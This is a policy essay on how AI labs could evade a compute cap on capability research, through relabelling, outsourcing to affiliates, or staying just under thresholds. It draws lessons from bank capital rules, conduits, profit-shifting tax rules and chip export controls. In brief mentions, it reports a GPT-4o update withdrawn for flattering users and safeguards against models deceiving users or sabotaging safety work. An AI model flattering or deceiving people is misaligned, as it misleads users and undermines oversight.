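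The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has since adopted a more objective boundary between the banking book and the trading book, with the stated aim of reducing arbitrage between them. Its current text relies largely on lists. Unlisted shares, property and loans to individuals and small firms must go in the banking book. Listed shares and anything a bank holds as a market-maker are presumed to belong in the trading book, and a bank that disagrees must give its supervisor evidence and get explicit approval. Supervisors can also demand evidence about most other assets and order the bank to move them.

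After a bank has assigned an asset to a book, it can move the asset to the other book only in extraordinary circumstances and with the supervisor's prior approval, and it must disclose the switch publicly. A change of intent does not justify a switch. The committee also removed the immediate financial benefit of switching. Suppose a bank needs $100 million of capital before a switch and $97 million after it. The supervisor adds a $3 million surcharge, so the total stays at $100 million, and the surcharge runs off as the assets mature. The supervisor doesn't have to work out why the bank wanted to switch, because the bank saves nothing at the time.

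The surcharge is a well-designed answer to relabelling, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works against banks trying to get round it. In August 2026 the European Banking Authority advised national supervisors in the EU not to prioritise enforcing the boundary (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, 2026, *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations*). The advice accompanies a pending EU act on market risk. It would last until the end of 2029 or until the EU clarifies the boundary in law, whichever comes first.

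### The Volcker rule and the permitted activity next door

The Volcker rule, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, bans American banks from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own profit. It permits market-making, in which a bank buys from customers who want to sell and holds the assets until other customers want to buy. A proprietary trader and a market-maker buy for different reasons, but they can hold the same bond for the same number of days, and both gain if its price rises.

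In 2013 regulators tried to define this more precisely by limiting a market-maker's holdings to what it could reasonably expect customers to want in the near term. Banks had to estimate that demand themselves. In 2019 regulators relaxed the requirement by presuming that a trading desk complied if it stayed within internal limits the bank had set based on expected demand.

Keppo and Korte (2018), in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, compared banks affected by the rule with unaffected banks after its announcement. The affected banks cut their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34 percent more than the others. Their overall risk did not fall, because they took more risk elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that they also made riskier trades and hedged their ordinary lending less. Keppo and Korte's explanation is that each bank aims for a certain level of risk and finds another way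 to reach it when a rule blocks one.

In *Full compliance?*, Keppo and Korte make clear that their study covers early compliance, and the rule took years to come fully into force. In conference slides on the same research, Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015) did not expect banks to have to comply fully before 2017. Later evidence is more favourable to the rule. In *Banks as Regulated Traders*, Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2021) used weekly data on trading profits and found that American banks had large exposures to the stock market before the rule and reduced them afterwards. The two results are compatible, because a bank can trade fewer shares and still take as much risk overall. The rule seems to have reduced some of the trading it was aimed at without clearly making banks safer.

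A compute cap could have a similar result even if nobody mislabels anything. If a lab aims for a certain rate of progress, as banks seem to aim for a level of risk, it will respond to a cap by trying to get more out of each permitted experiment. Officials would see the restricted share fall and might conclude that research had slowed when it hadn't.

### An invented lab with 100 units of compute

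Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 45 for capability research, 10 for risk mitigation and 45 for serving customers, which is roughly how SB 27's monthly reports would categorize it. A law then caps capability research at 35 percent of the total. The table compares one response that legislators would want with three that leave the research unchanged.

| Response | Reported research | Reported risk mitigation | Serving | Total | Reported research share | Research actually done |
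|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 45 | 10 | 45 | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| Move 10 units from research to serving | 35 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| Relabel 10 research units as risk mitigation | 35 | 20 | 45 | 100 | 35% | 45 |
| Add 29 units of serving | 45 | 10 | 74 | 129 | 34.9% | 45 |
| Relabel 5 units and add 15 of serving | 40 | 15 | 60 | 115 | 34.8% | 45 |

Relabelling is easy, but the lab would have to report 10 units of capability research as safety work, and half of its reported safety work would then be mislabelled. That is a larger share than at the ninetieth percentile of Chinese firms in the InnoCom study, so inspectors might well notice. Doubling its reported safety work would also make the lab look unusually responsible.

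Adding 29 units of serving costs money, though customers help pay for the chips, and the lab doesn't have to mislabel anything. It may not even intend to avoid the cap, since a growing company buys chips to meet demand. The lab in the last row combines relabelling with added serving, so it has fewer doubtful labels to defend than if it only relabelled, and fewer chips to buy than if it only added serving.

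A share cap also requires a lab to cut more research computing if it switches chips off than if it moves them to another use. Switching chips off shrinks the total along with the research, so this lab would have to switch off about 15.4 units to bring its reported share down to 35 percent, compared with moving 10 units to another use. The cap therefore rewards a lab for keeping its chips busy with other work, which might also be useful for research.

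### Work that fits both labels

Some of this relabelling would be hard to call dishonest, because a lot of safety research makes models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A regulator in 2021 could reasonably have classified that project as risk mitigation, and the method later made chatbots commercially useful.

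The problem extends to how researchers measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two rose together on many benchmarks. A lab could improve its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues suggest reserving the safety label for progress that can be separated from general capability. This would make a useful legal definition where it works, but applying it requires an experiment's results, and a lab has to label its compute before running the experiment.

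Serving customers is no clearer as a category. A lab can train on customers' conversations and use their reactions to learn which of two versions people prefer. In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal for a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the model flattered people. The chips that produced those conversations were both serving customers and generating training data. If a lab gives half its users an experimental model to see how they respond, it could reasonably count that compute as either serving customers or research.

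If a law defines serving as running a finished model for users, much automated AI research could count as serving on a plain reading, because the lab's own staff are users too. Drafters could avoid this by limiting serving to use by people outside the company and classifying internal use by the project it supports. Even then, they would need a rule for outside use that a lab also treats as an experiment.

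### Three arguments over labels at Google and OpenAI

AI companies have already had public disputes over whether a label relieved them of a safety obligation. The three best-known cases show how much can depend on a label that the company itself applies, although none involved a compute cap and none establishes that a lab chose a label in bad faith.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google had promised to publish such information about its major models. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared about three weeks after the release. In August, after a great many people had used the model, 60 British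 parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, its version of a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which now sponsors SB 27, argued that the model's improved performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI later said that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than its o3 model, so it raised different safety questions. That argument is reasonable if "frontier" means a company's most capable model, but a law using that definition would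 exempt every other model, including some that would have led the field a few months earlier.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required safeguards against the model misbehaving, such as by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in this model, and that it was confident it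 had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted its wording and judged whether the model met the condition. An outsider could only compare the published text with the release. If a compute cap gave a lab the same freedom to define risk mitigation, outsiders would probably have as little evidence in disputes over the cap.

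### Making a new label worth less

Definitions work best when they refer to something an inspector can observe. The Basel lists do this when they assign unlisted shares to the banking book, because an inspector can check whether a share is listed. The Volcker rule relied much more on the purpose of a trade, which left regulators estimating what customers might want. For AI, drafters could list a few activities that count as risk mitigation, such as monitoring deployed models, securing their weights and testing for dangerous abilities. They could presume that any other experiment is capability research if its results go into training the next model. A lab that disagreed would have to show evidence and obtain approval, as a bank does.

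This would push some good safety research into the restricted category. If the list covered only 6 of the invented lab's 10 units of risk mitigation, its research total would be 49 units, and it would have to move 14 of them elsewhere. The four unlisted safety units would compete with capability experiments for space under the cap, and a lab in a race might drop the safety work first. A minimum share for listed safety work wouldn't protect those four units. A separate allowance for work with both purposes might, though labs would try to count as much work as they could under it.

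Asking for evidence before the work starts has the best record of any remedy here, because Britain's error rate fell by more than half after HMRC began demanding it and carrying out more checks. A lab could register each project with a description, a responsible person and the intended use of the results, but it couldn't do this for every experiment if agents run thousands of them. This information is of little use unless somebody checks a random sample. Suppose half of a lab's reported risk mitigation is mislabelled, as in the third row of the table, and inspectors draw ten jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size. The chance that all ten are genuine is about one in a thousand. If only 5 percent is mislabelled, the chance is about 60 percent, so a small sample would reliably catch only large-scale relabelling. This assumes that inspectors can recognise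 a mislabelled job.

Regulators could also watch the neighbouring category, as the economists did in China. If a lab's reported research falls by 10 units in the month a cap begins and its reported risk mitigation rises by 10, with the same staff and code, relabelling is the most likely explanation. Monthly reports would make this easy to spot if they started well before the cap. Otherwise the lab could relabel work before the reports began, which would make the baseline misleading.

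A regulator could deal with the switch itself by adapting the Basel surcharge. If the lab relabelled 10 units of research, the regulator would keep counting them as research, and the reported share would stay at 45 percent. But a lab could avoid this more easily than a bank can, because a bond may last ten years, whereas a lab may finish one experiment on Tuesday and start a very similar one under a new label on Wednesday. The regulator would therefore need to apply the old classification to the team, the code and the line of research for a fixed period, with an exception for projects that had really changed.

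None of this would stop the lab from adding 29 units of serving, since every label would be accurate. To prevent that, the law could fix the total at its level on some earlier date, or cap restricted research in absolute terms. An absolute cap of 35 units would catch a lab that buys more chips for customers, but not one that relabels 10 units as safety work. A regulator would therefore also need a rule that carried old labels forward, which would catch the relabelling but not the purchase. The regulator would have to revise the cap as chips improved, because 35 units of next year's hardware could do much more research than 35 units of today's.

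## Moving the work to another company or country

A rule that carries old labels forward can cover a project only while it stays inside the lab. The lab could have another company do the research and send back the results. If the law counts only what the lab does itself, the reported share falls and the lab still gets the better model. Banks moved loans off their books on a huge scale before 2008, and multinational companies still shift taxable profits abroad. Chinese AI companies have done something similar with American chips. Nobody has documented a frontier lab moving research out to escape a limit, since no such limit has been in force.

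### How banks used conduits

A conduit was a legally separate company that a bank set up to buy and hold loans and similar assets (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*). These assets, such as mortgages, would pay out over three to five years. The conduit funded them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a short-term debt secured on the assets. Most of this paper fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by selling new paper. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which want somewhere safe to keep cash for a few weeks.

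A fund might hesitate to buy if the conduit could fail to sell its next batch of paper, so the bank promised to pay off maturing paper itself. Under the most common version, a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the conduit's assets were not in default. Regulators took the guarantee to cover a shortage of cash but not bad loans. But banks defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers in arrears. Investors who saw trouble coming could wait a few weeks for their paper to mature and collect the full amount before the assets officially defaulted. The bank therefore kept nearly all the risk of the loans, in return for a fee or the conduit's profits.

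A bank also needed far less capital for loans in a conduit than for loans on its own balance sheet. It had to hold $8 against $100 of ordinary business loans on its balance sheet. Until 2004, an American bank held nothing against a liquidity guarantee lasting a year or less. Four US regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), then required banks to count 10 percent of the guaranteed amount as if it were a loan (OCC, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, 2004). For $100 of business loans in a conduit, the bank therefore held 8 percent of $10, or $0.80.

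Banks saved the same proportion of capital on safer assets. Securities with the top credit rating had a risk weight of 20 percent, so $100 of them required $1.60 of capital on the balance sheet and $0.16 through a conduit. A bank that also promised to absorb credit losses on part of the portfolio saved less. If that promise covered 10 percent of $100 of business loans, the bank held the full $0.80 against that part and $0.72 against its liquidity guarantee for the rest, or $1.52 in total.

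The regulators originally proposed counting 20 percent of the guarantee. Seven commenters objected that this was too high given how little banks had lost on such guarantees, and the regulators largely agreed. But the record of low losses came mostly from good years, and the guarantees would cost banks the most in a crisis.

### Who lost money when the conduits failed

The market for conduits' commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the market for US Treasury bills. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had about $93 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than Citigroup's main regulatory capital. ABN Amro's conduits had paper outstanding worth more than twice ABN Amro's capital.

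On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Money market funds began to worry about the assets behind the conduits' paper, and many stopped renewing it. The market shrank to $833 billion by December. Yet investors lost very little. Only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value.

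Capital rules appear to have been an important reason banks set up conduits. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. Credit guarantees, which left the bank with almost the same risk but saved no capital, showed no such pattern. Spain and Portugal made banks hold the same capital whether assets sat in a conduit or on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but the difference between the two kinds of guarantee is hard to explain if conduits were simply a convenient way to invest.

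Conduits drew on older techniques. David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, described several in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). In one, a bank sold loans but agreed to absorb the first losses on them, so it kept most of the risk that anyone expected to matter. In another, which Jones called remote origination, a separate company made the loans from the start and the bank supported it with a guarantee.

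Suppose a bank agreed to absorb the first $3 of losses on $100 of loans. Under the American rules Jones described, it could have had to hold $3 of capital if it had made the loans and then sold them. If a separate company had made the loans, the bank would have had to hold 8 percent of $3, or $0.24, because regulators treated its promise as an ordinary guarantee. A rule that still applies to AI research after a lab moves it elsewhere has the same weakness, since the lab can arrange for new research to begin somewhere else.

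Jones also saw a benefit in these techniques. When the rules required far more capital than a loan's risk justified, arbitrage let banks keep making safe loans they would otherwise have given up. A lab could make the same argument if a badly drafted cap covered harmless research.

### How accountants changed the test

Regulators can respond to this move by counting a related entity's activity as the parent's own, which is called consolidation. The hard part is deciding which entities are related. The energy company Enron hid debts in separate companies before it collapsed in 2001. Afterward, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, tightened its test for consolidation. Its 2003 standard, FIN 46, and the revised version, FIN 46R, required a company to consolidate certain entities if it bore more than half of their expected risks and rewards.

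Banks responded by selling expected loss notes, whose buyers took on just over half of a conduit's expected loss. Because the buyer held most of the expected loss when the test was applied, the bank did not have to consolidate the conduit. The notes were tiny because conduits' assets had rarely defaulted. Acharya and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the notes came to about 0.1 percent of conduits' assets, or $1 million for a conduit with $1 billion of assets. If those assets then lost $50 million, the buyer would lose $1 million and the bank could lose the other $49 million. Bank of America's conduits came to about $53 billion in 2004, and the bank had kept $45.4 billion of that off its balance sheet.

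FIN 46 did have some effect. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of conduit paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the standard, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. They also found that banks carried out costly restructurings to avoid consolidation. The volume began growing again in late 2004, after banks had restructured and regulators had settled on the 10 percent charge.

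The 2004 capital rule further weakened the new accounting test by letting banks leave conduits out of their risk-weighted assets even when accountants made the banks consolidate them. The regulators refused to make the same exception for the leverage ratio. But that ratio counted only assets on the accounting balance sheet, so a bank that sold an expected loss note could escape both requirements. A backstop limit on AI research would fail in the same way if it used the same definition of the lab as the main limit.

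FASB replaced the test in June 2009 with two standards, FAS 166 and FAS 167, which took effect in 2010. FAS 166 abolished an exemption that had kept many passive entities off banks' books. FAS 167 made a company consolidate an entity if it both had the power to direct the activities that most affected the entity's performance and stood to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. The new test had no 50 percent threshold, so a company could no longer avoid consolidation just by selling a small note to somebody else.

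Bank regulators changed their rules to match. In the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2010), they admitted that banks had been more exposed to these structures than regulators had estimated, partly because banks had supported some of them without a contractual duty, to protect their reputations. The regulators ended the special treatment of conduits and let supervisors treat an entity as consolidated even when accounting standards did not. The industry asked for up to three years to adjust and got one year, split between a delay and a phase-in.

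*The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval* (Dou, Ryan and Xie, 2018) reports that the new standards moved roughly $811 billion of assets onto banks' balance sheets. About a tenth of this was in conduits, since investors had already abandoned much of that market, and most of the rest was in credit card trusts. The conduit market has never returned to its 2007 size, though probably more because of the run on it than because of the new test.

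Some lending then moved to where the consolidation rules didn't apply. For a bank whose newly consolidated entities held assets equal to 10 percent of its own, Dou and colleagues estimate that mortgages on the balance sheet fell by 3.15 percent of total assets. Only 0.55 points of this came from approving fewer mortgages, and the other 2.6 came from selling more of them, often to less regulated firms. Some banks also avoided consolidation by giving outside companies the power to manage the loans, including those in trouble. The standard allowed this because those banks had really given up control.

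### Profits that move with patents

Companies can also shift taxable profit between countries without moving most of the business. Suppose a software group earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 25 percent, so it owes $25 million. It transfers its patents and code to an affiliate, a company under the same ownership, in a country with a 5 percent rate. The operating company pays the affiliate $80 million a year to use them. It then owes $5 million on its remaining $20 million of profit and the affiliate owes $4 million, so the group's tax bill falls to $9 million, and its programmers can stay where they are.

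Tax law requires affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge, but a unique piece of software has no obvious market price. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. They inferred this from how much more profitable foreign companies' affiliates in those havens were than local firms.

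The global minimum tax, which dozens of countries have adopted, reduces the gain from shifting profits. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and calculates their tax rate separately for each country. In the example, the affiliate pays 5 percent on $80 million, so it owes another $8 million to reach 15 percent, ignoring an allowance for staff and physical assets. The low-tax country can collect this top-up. If it doesn't, the parent's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The group now pays $17 million instead of $9 million, which is still $8 million less than it would pay without shifting its profits.

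A tax haven that refuses to collect the top-up therefore gives the money to other governments without saving the company any tax. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent for large multinationals in 2025. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosts the negotiations, projected that the global minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. There is little evidence yet on how companies have responded, because the first reports, covering 2024, were not due until mid-2026.

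That projection also predates an exception for American groups. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD talks agreed that groups with American parents would owe top-ups only to the country where they book the profit. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets high taxes in one country offset low taxes in another. So the international backstop is weaker for these groups wherever the host country chooses not to charge a top-up.

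An AI limit could work the same way. If a lab moved research to a country with no limit, any country where the lab sells its products could count that research under its own law. That country couldn't undo the excess research the way it can collect unpaid tax, so it would have to fine the lab or restrict its sales. The American exemption also shows how hard such a system may be to maintain, since most leading labs have American parent companies.

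### Chinese labs and American chips abroad

AI work has also moved abroad to avoid a rule. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the restrictions to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Neither step generally stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in someone else's data centre.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from an unnamed Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data centre asked it to use a local company instead, it set one up with Malaysian directors. The company only wanted the trained model in China, so the chips could stay in Malaysia.

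In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

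American controls first depended on where a chip was, then on who owned the company receiving it, and now on who ultimately uses it. Under the new rule, using the subsidiary in Singapore or the local company in Malaysia should make no difference if the Chinese parent is identifiable. This is a form of consolidation, similar to combining the accounts of a parent and its subsidiaries, but applied to customers.

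The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works. A data centre might not know who ultimately controls a customer, and a Chinese company could move its headquarters or buy results from an independent foreign firm.

### How a frontier lab could do it

The invented lab described earlier uses 45 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, under a 35 percent cap. Suppose it transfers 16 of those 45 units to a separate company, which continues the same experiments and returns the results. The lab now reports 29 units of research out of 84, or 34.5 percent, and complies. If the regulator counts the two companies together, research is again 45 units out of 100.

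The lab needs to move even less if the affiliate is also its customer. It keeps all 100 units and rents 10 to the affiliate, which uses them for the lab's experiments. If the lab counts those 10 units as serving a customer, its reported research falls to 35 units out of 100. This is harder to challenge than just calling research something else, because the lab has a contract and an invoice to support the label.

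The lab could also imitate remote origination. It first complies honestly by cutting its own research from 45 units to 35 and moving the other 10 to serving customers. It then funds a start-up that buys 20 new units and uses them for research on the lab's behalf. The lab still reports 35 percent, but a consolidated count would give 55 units of research out of 120, or 45.8 percent. An inspector comparing the lab's old and new projects would find none missing.

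These moves are inferences, but labs already have business relationships that would make them possible. Frontier labs rent much of their compute, so a law that counted only the chips they own would miss that compute. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Elon Musk's xAI was raising money through a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. The purpose was to finance the chips, and nothing in the report suggested an attempt to avoid an AI safety rule. But the arrangement shows that a lab can easily use chips that another company owns.

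Labs also buy parts of the research process. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train models. A contractor that uses AI agents to design and test these tasks is arguably doing automated AI research. The lab might never count the contractor's compute, even though the lab trains its next model on the results.

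Ownership can also be a poor guide to who controls funded start-ups. OpenAI launched a start-up fund in 2021 that legally belonged to its chief executive, Sam Altman, until 2024. OpenAI described this as a temporary arrangement to get the fund started quickly and said Altman had no financial interest in it. A test limited to entities in OpenAI's own name would have missed the fund.

A California cap would have to count a lab's compute worldwide to have much effect. Many of the largest AI data centres in the United States are in other states, such as Texas and Tennessee, and OpenAI has announced projects with partners in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. California could more easily demand records from a company with offices in San Francisco than inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and a lab might challenge the state's power to regulate what it does there.

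Moving research out of the lab creates problems, and they are worse with a truly independent contractor than with an affiliate. The contractor may need the lab's code and its best unreleased model, which increases the risk of theft. Researchers also work faster when they can see each other's results and change direction during the day. An affiliate with the same staff, managers and software avoids most of these problems, but those ties also make it the easiest arrangement for a regulator to treat as part of the lab.

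### Counting work by control and results

The history of conduits suggests that a rule should apply regardless of who owns the organization doing the research or where it is located. A lab would have to count research as its own if it directed the work, or if it received the results earlier or on better terms than the public. FAS 167 requires a company to consolidate another entity only if it has both power over that entity and a financial stake in it. For AI research, either control or better access to the results should probably be enough, because a lab could let a contractor choose every experiment and still get everything it wanted.

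| Arrangement | Who directs the research | Who gets the results | Counted by ownership alone? | Counted by control or results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-owned affiliate | Lab | Lab | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre the lab rents abroad | Lab | Lab | No | Yes |
| Contractor | Lab or contractor | Lab | No | Yes |
| Start-up in which the lab has a small stake | Start-up | Lab, if it has early access | No | Yes, if it has early access |
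| Customer renting the lab's chips | Customer | Customer, or lab if the results return | As serving customers | As research, if the results return to the lab |
| Independent firm selling to several labs | Firm | Every buyer | No | Yes, but how much is unclear |
| Open publication | Authors | Everyone | No | No |

Inspectors would need evidence of control that they could check, such as who pays for the compute, who guarantees the lease on it, who owns the resulting code and models, and whose staff can log in to the experiments. The guarantee deserves particular attention because it revealed that the conduits were not independent. If a lab promises to cover a start-up's computing bills, or to buy its work whatever the outcome, the start-up is less independent than it appears from its list of shareholders.

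Spain and Portugal had a simpler rule. A bank needed the same capital for assets it guaranteed whether or not the conduit holding them was independent, so regulators did not have to decide whether it was. A legislature could similarly require labs to count all AI research that they pay for or guarantee, wherever it takes place. This would also cover some ordinary purchases, so it might need an exception for products that a supplier sells widely and did not develop for the lab.

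The test works less well for independent firms because several labs can benefit from the same research result, whereas a loan loss that one party pays doesn't have to be paid by the others. Suppose an independent firm uses 20 units of compute and sells its results to five labs. If each lab counts all 20, the regulator records 100 units of research when only 20 took place. If they divide the total, each counts 4 units but gets the benefit of 20. American bank regulators faced a milder version of this problem in 2010 and accepted some double counting, on the grounds that each bank's capital should reflect its own exposure. A similar argument supports counting all 20 units for each lab, but that would discourage labs from sharing even harmless research.

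A start-up could also do research for a year and then sell itself to a lab that had neither controlled the work nor received its results before the purchase. The regulator could then add that year of research to the lab's count. This would make such deals less attractive, but it would not undo the research.

Open publication probably has to stay outside the test. If a lab had to count every paper its staff read, the count would be meaningless, and a rule that penalised publication would push researchers towards secrecy. A lab could exploit this exemption by funding an institute that publishes everything. Its rivals would get the same results, but that disadvantage is small if the lab is one of very few companies with enough compute to use them.

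A tighter test may also shift work to firms that no limit covers, as happened with mortgage lending after 2010. Consolidation can't extend the limit to a company that does the restricted research for itself, with no help from the five labs SB 27 would cover. The legislature would have to cover that company directly, perhaps once its own research passed a certain size.

Even where the test applies, the result of an experiment can be a single sentence about which method worked, which a researcher can pass on in a phone call. Chips, payments and contracts leave better records. A regulator could therefore put the burden of proof on the lab. If the lab paid for an outside firm's compute and can't show what the firm did with it, the regulator would treat all of that compute as used for the lab's own research.

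## Staying below a threshold, or splitting work to fit under it

A lab that keeps all its research in-house can still escape a limit that applies only above a certain size. It can stop each training run just short of the threshold, or divide one large run into parts that each fit under it. Economists have measured how banks stay just below thresholds, and Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market show in detail how a company designs a product around a published threshold. The claim that frontier labs could do either is an inference.

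### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is the pile-up of firms just below a legal cut-off. To measure it, economists estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, using the pattern further from the cut-off or in earlier years. They then check whether there are more firms than estimated just below the cut-off and fewer just above it. Suppose 20 banks would normally have between $9.5 billion and $10 billion in assets, and 18 would have between $10 billion and $10.5 billion. If a new rule applies from $10 billion and the numbers become 27 and 11, about seven banks have probably stayed below $10 billion to avoid it.

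*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) applied this idea to American banks from 2001 to 2019. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed annual stress tests and other duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties above $50 billion. Banks then bunched just below both thresholds. They had not done so before the act, and they did not bunch at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the pattern. The bunching shrank after Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018.

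Economists can also use the amount of bunching to estimate how much the rules cost. A bank that would prefer to be far above the threshold loses too much business by shrinking, so only banks that would be slightly above it shrink. In the economists' model, one bank is indifferent between shrinking and complying. If *d* is the gap between the natural logarithms of that bank's preferred size and the threshold, the rules cost 1 − (1 + *d*)e^(−*d*) of its profits. Alvero and colleagues estimated this cost at 0.41 percent of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold and another 0.11 percent at $50 billion, far less than banks' own estimates. Putting 0.41 percent into the formula gives a *d* of about 0.09, which means that a bank with a preferred size of about $11 billion would shrink to $10 billion to avoid losing only 0.41 percent of its annual profits.

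Banks respond so strongly because a firm near its best size loses little by being slightly larger or smaller. The same is probably true of labs, since performance improves slowly as training runs grow, and a run that is a tenth smaller produces nearly as good a model. A lab might therefore keep a run below the threshold to avoid even a light reporting duty.

There are too few frontier labs for a regulator to detect bunching by counting the firms just below the limit. It could instead compare a lab's planned runs with its finished ones, or notice that several in a row had ended at 97 or 98 percent of the limit. If the purpose is to keep runs small, a lab that stays just below the limit is doing what legislators wanted, but the limit fails if the lab makes up for the smaller runs in a way that nobody counts.

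### Chips designed to fit an export limit

In October 2022 BIS, the American export control agency, restricted sales to China of chips that crossed both a computing threshold and a data-transfer threshold. The computing threshold was a score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processed. The data-transfer threshold was 600 gigabytes per second exchanged with other chips. Both matter in a large training run, where thousands of chips constantly share results.

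Nvidia's A100 chip reached both thresholds. About a month later the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but had a link speed of 400. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its much more powerful H100 chip, selling the modified version in China as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the slower links mattered less.

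In October 2023, BIS stopped using link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a computing score of at least 4,800. To stop customers from buying more small chips instead, it added performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. BIS also set lower thresholds, at a score of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 for most chips, above which exporters had to notify the government before exporting.

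| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free to sell until April 2025 |

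The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, had a computing score 1.3 percent below the new threshold. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave it the full 900 gigabytes per second, along with faster memory than the H100. The H20 was weak at pretraining but good at running finished models, which also made it useful for reinforcement learning.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a cut-off, she would "control it the very next day". The government did not require an export licence for Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025. Nvidia then recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

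The control did not last. In July 2025 officials told Nvidia they would grant licences for the H20, and in December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing score. A BIS rule of January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. By November BIS had turned its attention to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.

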